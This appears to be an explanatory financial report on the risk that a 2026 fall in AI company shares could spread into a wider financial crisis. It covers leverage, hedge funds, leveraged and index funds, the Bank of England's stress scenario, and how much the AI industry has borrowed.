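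The funding loop does not seem to have started. Anthropic raised more money in the middle of the fall than it had first planned, and Nvidia reported strong results and raised its 2027 revenue forecast. Investors may have feared that chip orders would shrink, but orders had not yet shrunk. Disclosure played a bigger part, mainly through companies that had been listed for years, such as Alphabet and Nvidia.

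Nvidia's recovery also points to causes other than the listing. Its shares rose 31% on 23 November, when the board voted to reinstate Huang, and regained about a third of what they had lost since October without any change in the supply of AI shares. But technology shares lost part of the gain the next day amid doubts about the AI boom, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026), and Nvidia ended November about 36% below its peak.

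On 25 November, Anthropic's shares rose while those of companies that supply AI infrastructure kept falling, as Deutscher reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026). Investors may have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic, which total-market index funds were also due to buy that day. They could equally have had more confidence in Anthropic's growth than in its suppliers', and one day's prices aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

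The S&P 500 ended November only 3.1% lower than it began, and AI shares extended their recovery on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The recovery came soon after investors had paid for Anthropic's shares, which is consistent with the supply explanation. But on 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 2.4%, with no large offering under way. The Straits Times attributed the drop mainly to a report that Nvidia would delay its quarterly filing, and also to the news of OpenAI's missed targets.

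## Whether a fall in AI shares would become a financial crisis

In one week of November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That was about three times the value of all US subprime mortgages in 2007, the risky home loans whose losses set off a global financial crisis. Yet the fall had little effect on other markets. Whether a bigger fall would do more damage depends largely on how much those who lost money had borrowed.

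### How borrowing turns a loss into a crisis

A saver who owns $100 of shares outright and sees them halve has $50 left and owes nobody anything. A bank is in a different position. For every $100 of loans and securities, it might have $8 from its shareholders and $92 from depositors and other lenders. The ratio of its assets to its own money is its leverage, here 12.5, and:

*loss of own money = leverage × fall in the value of the assets*

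An 8% fall therefore wipes the bank out. Depositors who fear this have a reason to withdraw their money early, since the bank pays the first to leave in full. To meet the withdrawals, the bank has to sell assets quickly, which lowers the value of similar assets at other banks. If banks stop lending to protect themselves, businesses with no connection to the original loss may be unable to pay their suppliers or staff.

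Banks own few shares, so a fall in share prices hurts them mainly when it leaves borrowers unable to repay their loans.

| | Dot-com crash | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 from peak to low | 49% | 57% |
| Main assets bought with debt | Telecoms networks | Homes |
| Fall in US output | less than 1% | about 4% |
| Highest US unemployment afterwards | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| US bank failures | 17 in 2000–2002 | 322 in 2008–2010 |

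Nasdaq companies alone lost about $5 trillion in market value in the dot-com crash. In April 2009, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected losses on American loans and securities to reach $2.7 trillion. The smaller loss did far more harm because homeowners had borrowed most of the price of their homes, and the firms that owned the mortgages had borrowed too, often with loans due the next day. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, had assets worth about 30 times its own money. The crisis caused much of the fall in share prices in 2008.

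The dot-com crash involved some debt as well. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in US history at the time. But many investors shared the losses, and banks had enough capital to absorb theirs. The recession of 2001 came mostly from companies cutting investment.

### Hedge funds and the banks that lend to them

Many hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy clients, borrow money, mainly from prime brokers. These are divisions of large banks that lend against the shares a fund keeps with them. In July, the Bank of England reported that hedge funds' share-trading balances with prime brokers had grown by about 40% in a year to a record. The funds had also crowded into particular industries, such as chipmaking.

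Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $200 million and buys $300 million of shares. If prices fall by 10%, it loses $30 million and has $70 million of its own money left. To bring its leverage back to three, it can hold only $210 million of shares, so it has to sell $60 million of the remaining $270 million. In general:

*forced sales ÷ original holding = fall in price × (leverage − 1)*

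The sales push the price down further, which forces the fund to sell again. If funds like this own 5% of a company's tradable shares, and selling 1% of the shares lowers the price by 1%, an initial fall of 10% grows to about 11%. If they own 20%, the fall grows to about 17%. It is therefore dangerous for many funds to crowd into the same industry, even when no single fund borrows very much.

The broker loses money only if the price falls faster than the fund can sell. At a leverage of three, the shares are worth less than the loan once they fall by more than a third. Archegos, Bill Hwang's investment firm, was much more leveraged than that when it collapsed in March 2021. Its banks lost over $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse, but the wider market barely moved.

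A hedge fund that loses money on AI shares may also sell its government bonds to repay its lenders. This worries central banks more, because the interest rates on those bonds affect what everybody else pays to borrow. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* reports that hedge funds had nearly £100 billion of borrowed money in British government bonds in November 2025. A few funds, mainly American-managed, had borrowed most of it and had to renew their loans very often. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* quotes the Bank of England's warning of "a feedback loop of further forced selling" if new loans became unavailable or too expensive.

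Pension funds can face the same loop. In September 2022, British defined-benefit schemes that had invested in government bonds with borrowed money had to sell them as prices dropped, which lowered prices further. The Bank of England stopped the loop by buying about £19 billion of bonds. Schemes have since kept more cash in reserve.

Hedge funds' leverage is the highest since the US Federal Reserve's data began in 2013, and a few funds account for most of it, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊志菁, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Fed's November stability report. The autumn fall in AI shares was a partial test of this risk. Some hedge funds cut their borrowing, which made the price swings larger, but the Bank of England found little spillover to other markets. It also said that hedge funds' net borrowing against British government bonds had fallen somewhat since July.

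### Funds that multiply each day's return

A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises a multiple of each day's return on a share or an index, usually double or triple. Individual investors are the main buyers. Such funds held about $200 billion in the United States in July, according to the Bank of England, and the ones that invest in AI shares had been growing especially fast.

A fund has to adjust its holdings every day to keep its promise. The table shows a double-leveraged fund on a day when share prices fall by 10%.

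| | Start of the day | After the fall | After the fund has traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $200 | $180 | $160 |
| Borrowing | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Investors' money | $100 | $80 | $80 |

The investors have lost 20%, as the fund promised. But it now has $180 of shares for $80 of investors' money, which is more than double, so it sells $20 of shares before the close. On a day when prices rise by 10%, it has to buy $20 instead. The rule is:

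*daily trade = leverage × (leverage − 1) × investors' money × the day's price change*

These funds always buy after a rise and sell after a fall, which also costs their investors money. If prices return to their starting level the next day, the fund in the table ends with $97.80 instead of $100.

If double-leveraged funds held the whole $200 billion, a 10% fall in the market would make them sell $40 billion of shares in a day. Triple-leveraged funds would sell three times as much. Forty billion dollars is less than 0.1% of the US market, and even if each dollar sold lowered the market's value by $5, prices would fall by only about 0.3%.

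The effect could be larger in a single industry. If a quarter of the money were in double-leveraged funds for chip makers, the 10.7% fall in chip shares on 20 November would have forced those funds to sell almost $11 billion, most of it near the close. The Bank sees similarities with the weeks before the brief but sharp sell-off of summer 2024, when forced trading made price swings much larger.

### Whether savers would leave index funds

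Ordinary index funds are far bigger. Exchange-traded share funds without leverage hold about $15 trillion in the United States, and most of them follow an index. If savers withdrew 2% of that, the funds would have to sell $300 billion of shares, or 0.4% of the market. With a multiplier of 5, the market would fall by about 2%.

An index fund that doesn't borrow can't collapse the way a bank can. It pays departing savers the market price on the day, so they gain little by leaving early. And a saver who sells units of an exchange-traded fund often sells them to another saver, in which case the fund doesn't have to sell anything.

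In past crashes, most of these savers stayed invested. Investors withdrew $234 billion from US share mutual funds in 2008, according to the Investment Company Institute, but they put $177 billion into exchange-traded funds, most of which followed indexes. When prices fell by a third in early 2020, fewer than one in 200 of Vanguard's investors moved everything into cash. Many people save through their employer, and their contributions keep buying shares every month unless the saver stops them. Target-date funds also buy shares after a fall.

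The recoveries after 2008 and 2020 began quickly, though, with a lot of help from central banks. The dot-com crash lasted more than two years, so it is a better test of whether investors will hold on through a long fall. In 2002, share mutual funds, which were mostly actively managed then, had their first net outflow since 1988: $28 billion, or less than 1% of their assets. Index funds now hold a much larger part of the market, and many people who save in them have never experienced a long slump.

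Index funds might still make a fall worse without any withdrawals. In an analysis for the European Central Bank, Siciliano (2024) cites evidence that index investing makes shares move together more, because money flows into and out of all of them at once. Siciliano adds that euro area savers are exposed to this mainly through their large holdings of US shares.

### Households that spend less

People who feel poorer spend less, even if they sell nothing. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that Americans cut their yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar they lose on shares. The table applies this estimate to a market worth $70 trillion and assumes that American households bear 70% of the loss.

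| Fall in US shares | Households' loss | Cut in yearly spending | As a part of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.9 trillion | $157 billion | 0.5% |
| 25% | $12.3 trillion | $392 billion | 1.3% |
| 45% | $22.1 trillion | $706 billion | 2.3% |

Spending cuts of this kind build up over a year or two, so a brief fall in share prices like this autumn's has little effect. The wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so the cuts would hit expensive restaurants and holiday companies sooner and much harder than grocers. Workers at those businesses could lose their jobs even if they own no shares.

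Companies would cut spending too, as they did in 2001. The Bank of England noted in July that analysts expected the five hyperscalers to invest over $1 trillion in 2028, up from a forecast of under $600 billion in December 2025. If the hyperscalers halved that spending, the cut would equal about 1.6% of today's US output, although much of it would fall on chip makers in Asia.

Central banks would normally respond to a crash by lowering interest rates. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001, and from 5.25% to almost zero in 2007 and 2008. Inflation and energy prices are now high, and traders expect the Fed to raise rates. It could still cut them in a crash, but it would be more hesitant if consumer prices kept rising.

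### The Bank of England's scenario

The Bank of England has estimated how a severe fall in AI shares would affect the British economy. In its scenario, investors decide that AI will be less productive and less profitable than they had hoped. US shares then fall by 45% over six quarters, and the dollar weakens for a long time. Companies' borrowing costs also rise, as the credit spread, the gap between their interest rates and the government's, widens by 3.5 percentage points.

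An S&P 500 fund would lose 25% if the AI shares that make up half of it lost half their value and the rest held steady. A 45% fall could happen if AI shares lost 60% and all the others lost 30%. A saver with $100,000 in the fund would then be left with $55,000.

The shocks lower UK output by 2.2 percentage points. The Bank gives the proportions of this fall due to share prices and credit spreads, and the last column shows them converted into percentage points of output.

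| Cause | Part of the fall in UK output | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wider credit spreads | about 50% | 1.1 |
| Lower share prices | about 36% | 0.8 |
| Everything else | about 14% | 0.3 |

More of the damage therefore comes from higher borrowing costs than from the fall in shares. A company that refinances £100 million of debt would pay an extra £3.5 million a year in interest, and might cancel an investment or cut jobs to afford it. A company whose loans run for another five years would be little affected at first.

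The Bank concluded that a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. In its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, British banks had enough capital to survive worse economic conditions. UK output fell by 5% in the 2025 test, more than twice as much as in the AI scenario. The tests are good evidence about the banks, but they cover other lenders and hedge funds much less directly.

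The scenario's most important assumption is that the markets for US and British government bonds keep working well, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more significant otherwise. Investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, which would make government debts easier to repay. If they stopped expecting this, they might demand higher interest from heavily indebted governments just as share prices were falling. A ten-year bond loses about 8% of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point, so the bonds that usually protect a pension fund in a crash would add to its losses.

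The Bank also left the effects of AI on jobs for later work and did not estimate how likely the scenario is. It was particularly concerned that several of the weaknesses it had found could cause trouble at the same time. The Bank of England said this had become more likely by November.

### How much the industry has borrowed

The scenario dates from July, when the Bank still considered existing AI debt fairly small. Borrowing has grown fast since then. These estimates cover different companies and partly overlap, so they can't be added together.

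| What the estimate covers | Amount | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bond sales in 2026 | over $305 billion | Bank of England |
| AI-related debt issued by October 2026 | over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
| AI-related public debt outstanding | over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Future leases and guarantees for data centres | about $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Hyperscalers' debts and other commitments | over $4 trillion | Bank of England |

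The $3 trillion figure comes from 财联社 (2026), a Chinese news agency. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the $4 trillion combines existing debt with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Most of the $4 trillion is the cost of things the companies plan to use, and they would lose only part of it in a bust. According to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026), the November figure includes SpaceX as well as the five hyperscalers the Bank counted in July.

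Estimates of AI's share of the bond market also vary with the definition. The hyperscalers account for about 8% of bonds issued this year by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar. The Federal Reserve's figure is about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023, but it includes other AI-related borrowers and leaves out banks' bonds, as 樊志菁 notes.

AI companies' outstanding public debt of $1.1 trillion is about as large as the US subprime mortgage market was in 2007 ($1.3 trillion). Because the US economy has more than doubled since then, the AI debt equals about 3.5% of yearly output, compared with 9% for subprime. Including the $3 trillion of leases and guarantees raises the AI figure to 13%, so size alone gives little reassurance that a fall in AI shares would not become a financial crisis.

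The terms of the loans are more reassuring, because most of the debt for AI investment runs for over ten years and the lenders can't suddenly demand repayment, as Lehman's could. Most hyperscalers also have high credit ratings and large profits from other businesses.

Long loans suit buildings better than chips, though even a data centre may become outdated well before its debt matures if it can't supply enough power or cooling for newer chips. Until now, borrowed money has mostly paid for buildings and facilities, but JP Morgan expects chips to need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years, according to the Bank of England. Nobody knows how long those chips will remain useful. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, but faster progress could make chips obsolete sooner.

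AI companies also account for a growing share of riskier borrowing. In the first half of 2026, they issued 41% of new US high-yield bonds (bonds from companies with weaker credit ratings), not counting refinancing. At the end of 2025, they had made up only 1% of an index of such bonds. In private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies, AI's share of financing rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, the OECD estimates. Some private credit funds for individual investors have already limited withdrawals this year, and a wave of AI defaults would put them under more strain.

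### Debts that don't appear on the balance sheet

Hyperscalers often leave the borrowing to a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own one project. Suppose one spends $10 billion on a data centre, borrowing $9 billion and raising the other $1 billion from investors. A hyperscaler rents the site and guarantees that it will be worth at least $7 billion when the lease ends.

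If demand for AI disappoints, the hyperscaler leaves and the vehicle sells the site for $4 billion. The hyperscaler pays $3 billion under its guarantee, the investors lose their $1 billion, and the lenders get back $7 billion of their $9 billion. Before the bust, the hyperscaler's balance sheet may have shown little or none of this debt, so someone who judged the company by its reported borrowing would have missed the $3 billion guarantee. The lenders' $2 billion loss might fall on an insurer or a private credit fund.

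Chip makers give similar guarantees. According to 樊志菁, they often promise a minimum resale value for the chips that smaller AI companies buy with borrowed money. The chip maker is most likely to lose money on such a guarantee when used chips are cheap, which is probably also when its sales of new chips would be falling. The Federal Reserve concluded that these companies could lose much more in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

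In November, the Bank of England called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it was increasing the risk that trouble in one part of the system would spread to others. Investors who don't know which funds and insurers hold the bad loans may refuse to lend to any of them, as happened in 2007 and 2008.

### Why raising money from shareholders helps

The table shows who would bear the loss if a company built $100 billion of data centres that turned out to be worth only $50 billion.

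| How it paid | Shareholders lose | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion of debt, $20 billion from shareholders | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| $20 billion of debt, $80 billion from shareholders | $50 billion | nothing |

The total loss is the same whether AI is financed with shares or debt, but shareholders can lose money without going bankrupt or cutting off credit to anyone else. The Bank of England therefore said that financing AI with shares could be good for financial stability. Share financing gives companies more room to borrow later, makes lenders more confident and lets investment continue.

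The more money AI companies raise from shareholders, the smaller the risk of a banking crisis, but the larger the part of any loss that falls on people with index funds and pensions. Most savers would probably accept that trade-off if they knew about it, because a banking crisis would hurt their jobs and homes as well as their shares.

So far, the listings have added to the industry's borrowing more than they have replaced it. Morgan Stanley expects debt to cover more than half of the outside money that data centres need between 2026 and 2028.

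The European Central Bank takes a less favourable view, warning that the wave of large offerings could signal the exuberance typical of the end of a boom (Mealha 2026, *The ECB draws parallels between the AI boom and the dotcom bubble*). Both central banks could be right, since a listing can make a crash less dangerous and still be a sign that one is approaching.

### Where the official assessments differ

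The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that euro area banks hold few AI shares directly but could lose money through their close links to investment funds and other non-bank firms. Those funds have invested heavily in AI, which exposes European savers to an American bust, according to Euronews' *ECB warns AI share boom could end in 'abrupt repricing'* (2026). Hyperscalers also sell bonds in euros, so investors in Europe can lose money as lenders too, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB named financing trouble and competition from cheaper AI models as possible triggers for a fall in AI shares.

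The Federal Reserve considers American banks sound and total household and business debt moderate, so it sees less danger there than in the mid-2000s. It expects investment in data centres to soon grow faster than telecoms investment did in the 1990s. When it asked market participants in September and October about the main risks to financial stability, they mentioned AI most often but thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could do the most damage. Many warnings about AI shares do not separate how likely a shock is from how bad it would be, as these answers do.

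The IMF's chief economist in October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, was less worried. He thought that the AI boom could end in a bust like the dot-com crash but that a wider financial crisis was unlikely, because companies had paid for most of their investment without debt. AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000. In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The Bank of England's estimate for Britain is over five times as large, mainly because the Bank assumes a much deeper fall.

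The IMF made both estimates before most of this year's borrowing. Hyperscalers' bond sales have more than doubled since 2025, so the argument that companies are funding the boom with their own cash is now much weaker.

By January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own jointly, had estimated that private credit loans to AI companies exceeded $200 billion, up from almost nothing about a decade earlier. They also found that AI companies paid about the same interest rates on these loans as other borrowers. Businesses whose share prices assume exceptional growth have uncertain futures and would normally pay more, so either lenders are charging too little for the risk or the shares are overpriced.
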